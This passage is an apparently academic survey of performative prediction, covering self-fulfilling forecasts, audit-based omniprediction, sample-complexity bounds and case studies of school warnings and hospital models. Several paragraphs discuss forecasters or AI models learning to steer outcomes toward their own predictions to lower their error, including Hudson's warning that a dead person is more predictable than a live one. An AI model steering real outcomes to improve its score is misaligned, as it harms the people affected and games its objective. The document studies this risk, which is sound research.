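This model passes every audit with zero error, so it is a performative omnipredictor. But it wrongly predicts a 40% chance of failure if the regulator announces 30%, so the filter discards 30% and the regulator announces 60%. Either announcement would be honest, but the bank fails twice as often after 60% as it would have after 30%.

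The opposite mistake would let a false announcement pass the filter. For another bank, the true chance after announcing 30% might be 45%, while the model predicts 30%. The filter would then accept 30% as true, and the audit couldn't reveal the error because no audited rule ever announces 30%.

To prevent this, the developer can add the filtered rule to the audit. Each time the model changes, the developer recomputes the rule and checks whether the model correctly predicts how many banks receive each of the four figures and then fail. In Kim and Perdomo's terms, this tests the rule, for each figure, against a loss that is 1 when the regulator announces that figure and the bank fails, and 0 otherwise. If the model gets one of these numbers wrong, POI-Boost can make its usual update. The proof that the algorithm stops doesn't depend on where a rule came from, so the limit on the number of updates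 stays the same.

If a filtered rule passes this audit, its forecasts are close to the real failure rates on average. Suppose the audit tolerates an error of 0.01 and a fifth of all banks receive the 30% figure. The model's average prediction for these banks is within five points of their real failure rate. The filter keeps each prediction within five points of 30%, so the real rate is between 20% and 40%. To promise depositors a narrower range, the developer would have to tighten both tolerances.

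The audit doesn't ensure that the filtered rule finds the best honest announcement. In the table, the filtered rule announces 60%, which is correct, so it passes. Adding "always announce 30%" to H would reveal the model's mistake about the 30% announcement, but this may not be enough when banks differ. Suppose that after a 30% announcement, the model predicts a 20% chance of failure for half the banks and 40% for the other half, while the true chance is 30% for all of them. The model's average prediction is right, so "always announce 30%" passes the audit, but the filter discards that announcement for every bank because neither prediction matches it. Kim and Perdomo's proof of near-optimality relies on choosing the lowest modelled loss among all decisions, and the filter removes some of them.

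### Training on a trial and retraining after deployment

Whether a method rewards self-fulfilling forecasts can change between training and use. Suppose a regulator runs a randomized trial, splitting 400 banks into four groups of 100 and announcing a different one of the four figures for each group. On average, 20, 30, 60 and 95 banks fail in the four groups. A model trained on these records minimizes squared error by predicting each group's failure rate. Depositors don't see the model's predictions during training, so it can't reduce its error by making failures more certain.

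Steering begins when somebody uses the finished model to choose an announcement. If they use squared error for this choice, they select 95% and cause the run, even though the model learned from data it couldn't influence. The separation therefore makes the model's estimates trustworthy, but doesn't determine what people do with them. (The trial isn't harmless either. It leads to 205 failures on average, compared with 80 if the regulator had announced 10% for every bank.)

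A learner can still be rewarded for self-fulfilling forecasts during training even if it never interacts with real depositors. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who can simulate people's responses can train a nearly optimal model without deploying anything. If the simulation reproduces the depositors' reactions and the objective is performative risk under squared error, training will settle on a forecast of 95% before any depositor has heard one.

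A learner can influence its own data without being rewarded for it. While Perdomo's forecaster is being trained, real people hear its forecasts, and their reactions become its training data. But its algorithm, K29, chooses each forecast to cancel past errors and never compares how predictable the outcomes would be under different forecasts. If it forecasts a bank run, the forecast may cause one that then enters its data, but K29 doesn't select the forecast for that effect on its score.

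Retraining on the results of deployed decisions restores the feedback that the trial removed. If the regulator announces 95% for every bank, the next year's records will contain only banks that received that announcement, about 95% of which failed. An analyst who omits the announcement from the data will conclude that the banks are very weak and recommend 95% again. Even an analyst who includes it will learn nothing about how banks fare under the other three figures.

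Keeping whichever model version scores best after launch also favors versions that steer outcomes toward their forecasts, even if every version came from a well-conducted trial. Population-based training had this effect in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Suppose one version announces a 10% chance of a bank run and another announces 95%, and their expected squared errors are 0.17 and 0.0475. With about 40 banks per version, the 95% version would usually score better and be kept, even though it causes runs.

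Hudson lists other ways an AI model might begin to steer outcomes even if nobody trained it on the effects of its predictions. It might be built to search possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score, or learn to do so. It might also learn from historical data, which its predictions couldn't affect, to seek high scores, and then continue after deployment, taking into account that its predictions now affect outcomes. Training on trial data doesn't rule this out, because the model's predictions can't affect those data either. The concern applies less to the model that POI-Boost produces, which only returns a probability for each decision. Any search for the best announcement happens in a separate step, where the user can inspect the loss.

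### Is steering the remedy or the fault?

People who agree on these calculations can still disagree about which forecasts are bad. In Perdomo's example with a gap of one percentage point, the calibrated mixture of 50% and 50.1% has an expected squared error of about 0.25, compared with 0.01 for always announcing 0 or always announcing 1. Perdomo considers the higher error a flaw in the mixture, because a good forecaster would "actively *steer* the data".

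This conclusion is limited because Perdomo sets aside the choice of loss and treats predictive accuracy as the main criterion, while noting that a loss can also favour a particular outcome. Perdomo also regards influence as the purpose of social prediction, since people predict disease in order to cure it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, similarly argues that developers who accept that their models affect people can look for ways to direct that effect towards better social outcomes.

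Hudson's argument, published a few months before Perdomo's example, leads to the opposite conclusion. Hudson warns that forecasters gain by making outcomes more certain, which could do harm in forecasts of inflation, crime or mortality. Citing Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Hudson gives the extreme case that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". On this view, the fall in error from 0.25 to 0.01 is itself a reason to worry. Firms can have similar incentives. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a platform that can learn what consumers already want or push their consumption towards whatever suits its objectives, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* warns that firms with enough influence can steer people towards more profitable outcomes.

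Suppose the event in the one-point example is a bank's failure. Always announcing 0 leads to failure 1% of the time, and always announcing 1 leads to failure 99% of the time. Both have a squared error of 0.01, so Perdomo's criterion treats saving the bank and ruining it as equally good. But a critic who rejected all steering would have to accept the calibrated mixture, under which the bank fails about half the time. Every announcement affects the bank, because it brings the true chance of failure to within one percentage point of the announced chance. To call one of them steering, the critic needs a baseline, such as the chance of failure if the regulator said nothing, and the example doesn't include one.

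Perdomo's complaint that the calibrated forecasts explain none of the variance also applies to the forecasts that steer the outcome. When the forecaster always announces 0, the outcome's variance is 0.0099 and the squared error is 0.01, so the forecast explains none of the variance. The error is lower because the outcomes vary less, and the forecaster knows no more about which banks will fail. This supports the critic's description of what happens, although the lower variance is a benefit if it means that almost every bank survives.

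The two standards rank the regulator's four announcements differently. Among the self-confirming forecasts, 95% is the best and 60% the worst by squared error, while 30% is the best and 95% the worst by number of failures. Squared error is therefore a reasonable guide only where the good outcome is also the more certain one, and a developer can't know whether it is without looking at the outcomes.

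A forecast of 95% can also be honest. Suppose another bank is insolvent and has a 95% chance of failing whatever the regulator announces. Then 95% is the only honest forecast, and announcing it causes no additional failures. A regulator who always announces 95% will record 95 failures in every 100 banks of either kind. Calibration tests and stability checks use only these records, so they can't distinguish a regulator who causes runs from one who reports insolvency. Doing so requires evidence about what would have happened after a different announcement, which a randomized trial can provide.

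## What the guarantees cost in data and computation

A randomized trial can show whether a regulator causes bank runs or only predicts them, but it assigns treatments at random and may need a great many participants. The number needed depends on how many rules, losses and decisions the model has to cover. Researchers know these requirements most precisely for ordinary prediction, where forecasts don't affect outcomes.

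### An omnipredictor for the price of one loss

An estimate of a coin's chance of heads from n flips is typically off by at most about 1/√n, so getting within ε takes about 1/ε² flips. Training a model for one loss also takes about 1/ε² samples, times a factor that grows slowly with the number of rules the model is compared with. Each sample is one person's features and outcome.

Omnipredictors used to need far more data than minimizing a single loss. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues' 2022 procedure had a sample bound of about 1/ε¹⁰. Ignoring constants, that is 10 trillion samples for ε = 0.05, compared with 400 for a single loss. Okoroafor and colleagues closed this gap in 2025 for a broad class of losses that includes every bounded convex loss. Their online method has a regret of about √(T log|H|) after T rounds, which is within a factor of √(log T) of the best possible for a single loss. They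 then convert the method into a predictor for new people, which draws its predictions partly at random.

Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, reached nearly the same rate with a fixed predictor for proper losses, the counterpart of proper scoring rules. Anyone who picks the best action as if a prediction were true has, in effect, a proper loss, so the result covers many kinds of user. On simulated data and a sales forecasting dataset, the new method and the randomized online methods had similar errors. Both did better than methods that repeatedly audit and update a predictor, a family that includes POI-Boost.

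These rates hold only because an omnipredictor is compared with a limited class of rules. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that if the comparison includes every possible rule, the learner has to learn p*(x) itself. With ten numerical features, and no assumption except that p* doesn't change too steeply, halving the average error in the estimate of p* can take about 4,000 times as much data.

### Why calibration takes more data

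Calibration is harder than omniprediction because calibration error is measured separately at each announced value. We add up the forecast errors at each value, take the absolute value of each total, and sum the results. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probabilities of a million events, all of them different, and announces them exactly. Each value then appears once, next to a single outcome of 0 or 1, so the errors can't cancel and the forecasts look badly miscalibrated. Rounding the forecasts groups events at the same value, which lets random errors average out, but it also adds rounding errors.

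| Number of values announced | Largest possible error from rounding | Typical error from luck, if probabilities are near ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 16,000 |

About 100 values is the best compromise here. For T events, it is about T^(1/3) values, and the total error then grows as T^(2/3).

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that if calibration must hold within groups, no forecaster can in general make the error grow more slowly than T^(2/3). The proof uses events whose features reveal their true probabilities, and three groups: forecasts well above the true probability, forecasts well below it, and forecasts close to it. If a forecaster moves forecasts away from the true probability to make errors cancel, the resulting errors still count in the first two groups. Errors from luck count in the third. If groups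 may depend only on people's features, the proof needs more groups, about log³T. Without groups, moving the forecasts in this way helps slightly, and the error can grow a little more slowly than T^(2/3).

A total error of T^(2/3) is an average of T^(−1/3) per event, which falls to ε when T is 1/ε³. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that a learner with a fixed set of samples also needs about 1/ε³ of them. The proof uses about 1/ε types of people, whose true probabilities rise in small steps, and a small collection of groups chosen so that any multicalibrated predictor must get these probabilities nearly right. Estimating one probability to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples, so estimating all of them takes about 1/ε³.

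If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, 1/ε² samples are enough, because the learner can estimate one average for each combination of groups. But ten overlapping groups can form 1,024 combinations, so this method needs up to 1,024/ε² samples. That is fewer than 1/ε³ only when ε is below about 0.001.

Omniprediction can still achieve the 1/ε² rate because, as Okoroafor and colleagues showed, an omnipredictor only needs the right number of cases above and below each cutoff. In the example with a million events, random errors at different predicted values partly cancel, so the total error above any cutoff is typically no more than about 500, however fine the grid is. Because the forecaster doesn't need to round, the error grows only as √T.

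Counting tests leads to the same conclusion. Noarov and Roth (2026) prove in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that a learner can pass any finite list of bounded tests with about log(number of tests)/ε² samples. If a predictor uses 1/ε different values, calibration requires one test for every way of assigning a plus or a minus to those values. That makes 2^(1/ε) tests, whose logarithm is about 1/ε, so about 1/ε³ samples are again enough. Cutoffs produce far fewer tests, so fewer samples are enough for them.

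Calibrated multiaccuracy, which the 2022 procedure aimed for, falls in between. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that the error of a fixed predictor trained on n samples can't shrink faster than n^(−2/5), so reaching error ε takes at least on the order of 1/ε^(5/2) samples. Calibration is easier with few announced values, because each then has enough data, but multiaccuracy may need many values to follow how p* varies with the features. Omniprediction methods that rely on achieving calibrated multiaccuracy therefore can't reach the single-loss rate.

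In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (November 2026), Lu, Noarov and Roth determined the rates up to logarithmic factors. With n samples and m announced values, learning adds an error of about √(m/n), and rounding to the nearest value adds about 1/m. The best m then gives an error of n^(−1/3), no better than multicalibration. They instead round at random, so that a prediction of 43.7% becomes 44% seven times out of ten and 43% otherwise. This leaves each person's average prediction unchanged. At each announced value, the people rounded up have slightly lower probabilities than announced and the people rounded down have slightly higher ones, and with a suitably spaced grid these differences nearly cancel. The rounding error falls to about 1/m², and the best m gives n^(−2/5). They also prove that deterministic predictors can't match this and need about 1/ε^(8/3) samples to reach error ε when there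 are few tests.

The next table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how quickly each requirement grows, not how many records a real project would need.

| Requirement, without feedback | Samples | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-lowest loss for one loss function | 1/ε² | 400 | 10,000 |
| Omniprediction | 1/ε² | 400 | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized predictor | 1/ε^(5/2) | 1,800 | 100,000 |
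| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed predictor | 1/ε^(8/3) | 2,900 | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8,000 | 1 million |

### How large a trial has to be

When decisions change outcomes, the learner needs data on every decision. Kim and Perdomo calculate how many trial records are enough to estimate the real loss of every rival rule under every listed loss, all to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. With m decisions, the number is

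n = 2 · ℓ_max² · m² · ln(2|H||L|/δ) / ε².

Suppose there are a million rules and 100 losses, the largest loss is 1, and ε and δ are both 0.05. The logarithm is ln(4 × 10⁹), or about 22.1. With two decisions, the trial needs 2 × 4 × 22.1/0.0025, or about 71,000 records. With ten decisions, it needs about 1.8 million.

Adding rules only slightly increases the data the trial needs. The trial has to estimate all 100 million pairs of a rule and a loss well at once, but the chance that a given estimate is off by more than ε falls exponentially as records accumulate. With a trillion rules instead of a million, the two-decision trial would need 115,000 records. If the developer deployed each rule separately, the same formula with m = 1 would require about 18,000 people per rule, or 18 billion people for a million rules.

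The number of decisions, m, matters more. For any given rule, only one record in m counts, and the calculation multiplies its loss by m. Kim and Perdomo use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average by the range of the numbers in it. That range is m here, so the number of records required grows with m squared. This overstates how many are needed. Most of the numbers are zero, so their variance grows only in proportion to m. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account and reduces the ten-decision trial to about 180,000 records. Kim and Perdomo say they chose the simplest analysis and that sharper bounds are certainly feasible.

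### The cost of auditing the model's own recommendations

The formula covers a single audit of the rivals, but POI-Boost also needs fresh records in every round for the rules that its own model recommends. For losses of at most 1, and leaving out constants, Kim and Perdomo's bounds for the whole algorithm are:

- labelled samples: m² log(|H||L|/δ)/ε² + m³ log(|L|m/(δε))/ε⁴
- unlabelled samples: m³ log(|H||L|m/(δε))/ε⁴

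A labelled sample is a trial record with its outcome, and an unlabelled one contains only a person's features. The first term in the labelled-sample count is the number of records needed for the single set that covers the rivals.

The second term is the data needed for the recommended rules. Each round needs about m² log|L|/ε² fresh records, and there can be m/ε² rounds, so the total is about m³ log|L|/ε⁴. The number of rivals doesn't appear in this term because the model recommends only one rule for each loss. The unlabelled samples are used to calculate modelled losses, which change for every rule whenever the model changes. These samples are usually easy to get, since a school already has its students' grades and attendance.

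We can estimate the second term by applying the one-round formula to the 100 recommended rules and dividing the permitted chance of failure equally among the rounds. With two decisions, there are up to 800 rounds of about 48,000 records each, or 38 million records in total, which is over 500 times the number needed to audit a million rivals. With ten decisions, the total is about 5.3 billion, more than any trial could supply.

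These are upper limits. In the subscription example, POI-Boost stopped after six updates, although its limit was 200. If six updates were enough here too, the seven audits would use about 340,000 records. The developer can also collect all the records in one trial and divide them among the rounds, because the trial assigns decisions without using the model.

Covering other populations increases the bounds, because ℓ_max is multiplied by the largest weight and the number of losses is multiplied by the number of weight functions. For the shift to the district that is 80% rural, the largest weight is 1.6. This raises the first labelled term by a factor of about 2.6 and the second by about 6.6, not counting any change in the logarithms.

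### Running time

The data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, but a program that checks the rules one at a time takes time proportional to the number of rules. In the two-decision example, checking 100 million pairs against 71,000 records takes about 7 trillion steps in each round.

Cost-sensitive classification replaces this search with two calls to a classifier for each loss. With 100 losses, that is 200 calls per round and at most 160,000 over 800 rounds. Kim and Perdomo prove that if the classifier runs in time polynomial in log|H|, POI-Boost runs in time polynomial in log|H| and proportional to the number of losses. No known classifier runs that fast for every class of rules, since the problem is hard in the worst case.

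The classifier must also detect small differences. After Kim and Perdomo rescale the penalties, it must find a rule with a negative average penalty whenever some rule averages −ε/(4mℓ_max) or lower, though the rule it returns may have only half that advantage. For ε = 0.05 and ℓ_max = 1, the threshold is −0.00625 with two decisions and −0.00125 with ten. If the classifier fails to find such a rule, the audit passes a model that should have failed, and the developer has no sign that the guarantee no longer holds.

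A user may want a model that works for every loss that depends only on the decision and the outcome. Auditing the rivals for multiaccuracy then takes 2m classifier calls per round, however many such losses there are. Auditing the recommended rules is much harder, because the simple method searches a grid over the 2m numbers that define a loss. If each number can take 21 values between −1 and 1, the grid contains about 194,000 losses for two decisions and 3 × 10²⁶ for ten. With ten decisions, replacing the 100 listed losses with this grid would require only about four times as many labelled samples, but it would multiply the number of losses to check by more than 10²⁴.

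Calibrating the model's whole list of m probabilities would avoid the search over losses but would need far more data. Collina and colleagues showed that, without feedback, multicalibrating d averages together takes about 1/ε^(d+2) samples. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to linked quantities such as a mean and a variance. If the same rate held for a model of ten decisions, it would need about 1/ε^12 samples.

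In ordinary prediction, too, methods that need little data can need a lot of computation. The method of Lu, Noarov and Roth for fixed predictors can take exponential time. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, learn an omnipredictor for outcomes with two or three categories from about 1/ε² samples, but don't claim a polynomial running time in general. For multicalibration, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) describes a method that calls a standard training routine instead of checking every group, and that also works for some infinite collections of groups.

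### Which of the faster rates survive feedback

A rate comparable to the 1/ε² rate for a fixed list of tests is also possible when forecasts affect outcomes. If the tests are continuous, Perdomo's bound for K29 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, although it grows with the number of tests and not just its logarithm. This doesn't conflict with the T^(2/3) result, because the groups and calibration checks in that result can be discontinuous in the forecast.

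*From Fairness to Infinity* notes that its online guarantees allow both features and outcomes to depend on earlier predictions. However, these guarantees are a form of performative stability rather than performative optimality. The paper leaves an online version of performative omniprediction to future work.

No published method appears to replace the 1/ε⁴ term with 1/ε² for performative omniprediction from trial data. Auditing the rivals already takes 1/ε², but the recommended rules are harder to audit because they depend on the model's predictions for all m decisions, so checking the cutoffs of a single probability isn't enough. Noarov and Roth's tests use only the prediction for the record being tested, so their theorem doesn't cover these rules directly.

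Noarov and Roth also removed randomness from the predictor. They argue that a randomized predictor treats identical people differently, is harder to audit, and produces results that are harder to reproduce. The best earlier bound for a fixed multicalibrated predictor was about 1/ε⁶, and they reduced it to 1/ε³.

A randomized predictor can lose its calibration if we draw one prediction for each set of features and keep it. Suppose an event never happens to half the population and always happens to the other half, and the features show who is in which half. A predictor announces ⅓ to people in the first half two thirds of the time and ⅔ otherwise, and does the reverse for the second half. It is perfectly calibrated, but fixing one of the two announcements for each half produces a calibration error of at least ⅙. Noarov and Roth use repeated observations of people with the same features to narrow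 the range of predictions the learner may give them. If nearly everyone's features are unique, this method can't narrow the range much, but drawing each prediction once then does little harm because the errors average out.

This can't work in general when forecasts affect outcomes. At the school that tutors every student with a forecast below 50%, repeated observations can't narrow the range, because the true probability depends on the forecast and no fixed forecast comes close to it. A performative omnipredictor avoids the problem because only the trial needs randomness, and the model and the rules it recommends are fixed.

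The last table compares the approaches, again leaving out constants and most logarithms. In it, ε is the error and ρ is the feedback strength, which determines whether retraining converges.

| Approach | Samples | Live deployments | Randomized decisions | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining until the model is stable | New data after each deployment | In proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), for ρ below 1 | None | One training run per deployment; PPAD-hard in general for ρ above 1 |
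| Stable mixture of models with k parameters, convex loss | New data after each deployment | About k log(1/ε) or 1/ε², depending on the method | A model drawn at random for each prediction | One gradient step or cut per deployment |
| Lowest performative risk, by deploying every rule | Number of rules × 1/ε² | One per rule | None | In proportion to the number of rules |
| Performative multicalibration with K29 | Number of tests × 1/ε² | A new forecasting rule after each person | A rule drawn at random for each published forecast | One binary search per forecast |
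| Performative omniprediction with POI-Boost | m²/ε² + m³/ε⁴ trial records | None beyond the trial | In the trial only | In proportion to the number of losses, given a fast classifier; exponential in m for all losses |
| Conditional forecasts with weighted scores | No bound, since the theory assumes forecasters know the probabilities | Ordinary use | Every action needs some chance | One forecast per action |
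| Conditional forecasts from two competitors | No bound, for the same reason | Ordinary use | None, if only the chosen action's forecast must be right | Two forecasts per action |

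## Do outcomes respond in the way the theory assumes?

POI-Boost's guarantee applies only if people respond to decisions as Kim and Perdomo assume, however large the trial. People's features must not react to the model, and each person's outcome must depend only on the decision that person receives. The guarantee also requires a small number of possible decisions, only two possible outcomes, and a way to assign decisions at random. School warnings come close to meeting these conditions, while credit scores and navigation apps often don't.

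### Features that react

A dropout warning can't change the test scores used to produce it, but it can change later ones. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied a state system that predicted students' dropout risk every year from grade 5 to grade 8. If a grade 5 warning leads to tutoring, the tutoring may raise the test scores used for the grade 6 prediction. The assumption that predictions don't change their inputs therefore suits a single warning better than a series of them.

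Credit applicants violate the assumption when they alter their records to suit the lender's model. Researchers call this strategic classification, and Kim and Perdomo explicitly exclude it. Suppose that in a trial, 90 of 100 applicants with no missed payments repay a loan, and 60 of 100 with missed payments do too. The lender then lends only to people with clean records, and half of the second group hide their missed payments. Now 150 applicants appear to have clean records, and 120 of them (90 + 30) would repay. The repayment rate for a clean record has fallen from 90% to 80%, so the response function has changed.

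Universal adaptability doesn't help, because it allows for changes in how many people have each set of features but not in the outcomes of people with those features. It could help if the applicants' reliability had improved as much as their records, since a clean record would then still mean a 90% chance of repayment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a similar problem in hospitals, where patients may exaggerate their symptoms if they know a high-risk rating brings extra care.

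### Outcomes that depend on other people's decisions

Suppose 1,000 drivers leave a concert and a navigation app sends half of them, chosen at random, down a side road. Of the drivers on the side road, 90% get home within 30 minutes, compared with 60% on the main road. A model trained on these records recommends the side road to everyone. With 1,000 cars on it, only 20% get home within 30 minutes.

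The audit can't reveal this error because the reweighting identity uses the drivers who took the side road in the trial to estimate what would happen if everyone took it, and each of those drivers shared the road with only 499 others. The app's developer could instead treat the whole evening's traffic split as the decision, but each evening would then supply one record rather than 1,000.

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that schools meet this condition only if helping one student doesn't reduce the help available to others. With a fixed number of tutors, a new warning for one student may take a place from another. In a preliminary study, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that models fitted to data from a whole network of people can capture some of these spillovers, which experiments on one person at a time miss.

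### Few decisions, two outcomes and random assignment

Wisconsin's system had three possible decisions (the risk label given to each student) and a yes-or-no outcome (whether the student graduated on time). A lender that can set any interest rate from 5% to 25%, in steps of a tenth of a point, has 201 possible decisions, and the trial size that Kim and Perdomo calculate grows at least with the square of the number of decisions. Some outcomes, such as travel time, aren't yes-or-no. A developer can record whether a trip took more than 30 minutes, but then the model can't help a driver who cares whether the trip takes 35 minutes or an hour.

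A publisher can easily send reminders at random. For a lender, random predictions would mean random interest rates, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently rules out. Schools fall in between. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial by the US Department of Education, which randomly chose about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. Such a trial measures the average effect of adopting a system on a school, but it doesn't reveal p*(x, d) for individual students, because they didn't receive warnings at random.

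### How much Wisconsin's warnings changed graduation

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the labels without a trial. The Wisconsin system predicts each student's chance of graduating on time, with a margin of about three percentage points either way. Students whose whole range is below 78.5% get a high-risk label, those whose whole range is above it get a low-risk label, and the rest get a moderate-risk label. The labels therefore change at predictions of about 75.5% and 81.5%. Students just above and below a cutoff are nearly alike apart from their label, so a jump in graduation rates there measures the label's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

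| Change of label | Students near the cutoff | Estimated change in graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Both estimates have the sign a school would hope for, since a good warning helps prevent the outcome it predicts, but both intervals include zero. Even the upper end of the second interval is far below the 40-point effect in the invented tutoring example.

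An omnipredictor can miss effects smaller than its error tolerance ε. If a high-risk label raises every student's chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, a rule that never assigns the label is within 0.05 of the best rule for the loss 1 − y, so an omnipredictor with ε = 0.05 could miss the only effect the school cares about. Reducing ε to 0.01 would multiply the two main terms in Kim and Perdomo's sample bound by 25 and 625.

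The estimates apply only to students near the cutoffs, and they measure the effect of the label, not of the help that followed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the labels. A weak effect could mean that the help didn't work or that students never received any. A model trained on these records would predict how students respond to a label under the schools' existing habits, and a new tutoring budget could make it out of date. Correcting it would take years, because the outcome of an eighth-grade warning isn't known for about four years.

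The system ranked students well. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and under 70% of high-risk students. But its predictions were too low, by different amounts for different groups. Among students who graduated 80% of the time, White students had predictions of around 35% and non-White students around 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have put White students ahead of non-White students at equal risk. Predictions also look too low when a warning leads to help that works, but an effect of about five points can't explain the 45-point gap for White students unless the help works much better for students far below the cutoff.

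Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could have prevented as many dropouts by choosing students according to their school and district. They assume that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, so a more detailed model of individual students may add little.

### Medical models that stay accurate while harming patients

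In Wisconsin, a high-risk prediction was a reason to give help. Doctors sometimes do the opposite and withhold a burdensome treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and the hospital treats only the patients predicted to live longer, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help most.

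With made-up numbers, and a rule of treating patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%, the results might be:

| Tumour | Patients | Survivors when all receive treatment | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Using the model leads to 20 more deaths, yet its AUC, a common measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half. It rises because withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between the two groups of patients.

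A calibration check would detect the change at first, since the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. But if the hospital refits the model to the new records, it will predict 20%, still below the cutoff. The hospital will keep withholding treatment, and the model will now pass every calibration test.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model of this kind is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has made no difference to patients. The model gives each group a single prediction, which can be right both times only if the group's survival rate stays the same. So either the group's treatment didn't change or the treatment has no effect on that group. A model of p*(x, d) avoids this limit because it makes a separate prediction for each treatment. For fast-growing tumours it would predict 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without,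 and both predictions would stay correct whatever the hospital decided.

Managers who watch only the AUC might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that saves lives. If a hospital that used to treat nobody starts giving an effective drug to high-risk patients, the AUC can fall because those patients now do better.

These results come from proofs and simulations, not patient data. The proofs cover a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In the simulations, some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment's effect didn't differ much between groups. The work shows that a model can predict accurately and still harm patients under ordinary conditions, but not how often this happens in hospitals. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a particular model helps by giving it to randomly chosen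 caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

### Learning the response from ordinary records

When a trial isn't possible, an analyst may have only the records of a deployed model. If its predictions are a fixed function of people's features, these records can fit many different response functions. Suppose the average outcome is 0.3x + 0.5ŷ, where ŷ is the prediction, and the deployed model always predicts ŷ = 0.8x. The average outcome in the records is then 0.7x, and all three of these formulas fit perfectly:

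| Formula | Average outcome if a new model predicts 0.4x |
|---|---|
| 0.7x, so predictions have no effect | 0.7x |
| 0.3x + 0.5ŷ, the true response | 0.5x |
| −0.1x + ŷ | 0.3x |

More records from the same model wouldn't help us choose between them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identified three situations, each of which resolves the ambiguity in a different way.

If the deployed model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes, its extra complexity also appears in the outcomes. Suppose the model predicts 0.8x + 0.1x² and the average outcome becomes 0.7x + 0.05x². An analyst who knows that the direct effect of x is linear can attribute the x² term to the predictions and calculate their effect on the outcome as 0.05/0.1, which gives the correct coefficient of 0.5. But if the direct effect might also be curved, the analyst can't tell how much of the x² term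 comes from the predictions.

If predictions take only a few values, the analyst can measure jumps in outcomes at the cutoffs, as in Wisconsin. To apply the result to people far from a cutoff, the analyst must assume separability, meaning that a given change in the prediction shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount. This assumption would give wrong answers in the subscription example, where a reminder makes one subscriber more likely to renew and another less likely.

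Neither assumption is needed if the old model randomized its predictions and had some chance of giving each person the prediction that the new model would give.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census records with simulated responses. When the deployed model was a fixed linear function, an analyst's model that took the predictions as an input attributed the outcome entirely to them. It did worse on a new deployment than a model that ignored the predictions. In each of the three favourable situations, including the predictions reduced the error to about the level of a model trained on data from the new deployment, and even a little randomness was enough to achieve this. However, the simulated responses were separable, so the experiment doesn't test the method on non-separable responses.

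An analyst knows everything that went into a prediction computed from recorded features, which isn't true of most decisions. A counsellor who assigns tutors, for example, may consider things the records leave out, such as trouble at home. The analyst may therefore be able to estimate the effect of a label from ordinary records, even when they can't estimate the effect of tutoring.

### Testing whether predictions matter at all

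Before modelling the response, a developer can check whether there is one by using Gower-Winter and Krempl's test, which assigns predictions at random. If outcome 1 occurs at rates a and b in the two groups, and the developer compares them with a chi-squared test, their estimate of the number of people needed per group is

N = 3.84 · [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where 3.84 is the chi-squared value needed for significance at the 5% level. At this size, an average result only just reaches significance, so the test detects the effect about half the time. A standard power calculation shows that detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many people.

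| Outcome rates in the two groups | People per group, 50% chance of detection | People per group, 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 12 | 24 |
| 80% and 85% | 440 | 900 |
| 80% and 81% | 12,000 | 25,000 |

An effect like the one estimated for Wisconsin's high-risk label falls in the middle row. If the state had assigned that label at random to half of the 1,888 students near the cutoff, the confidence interval would have been about half as wide.

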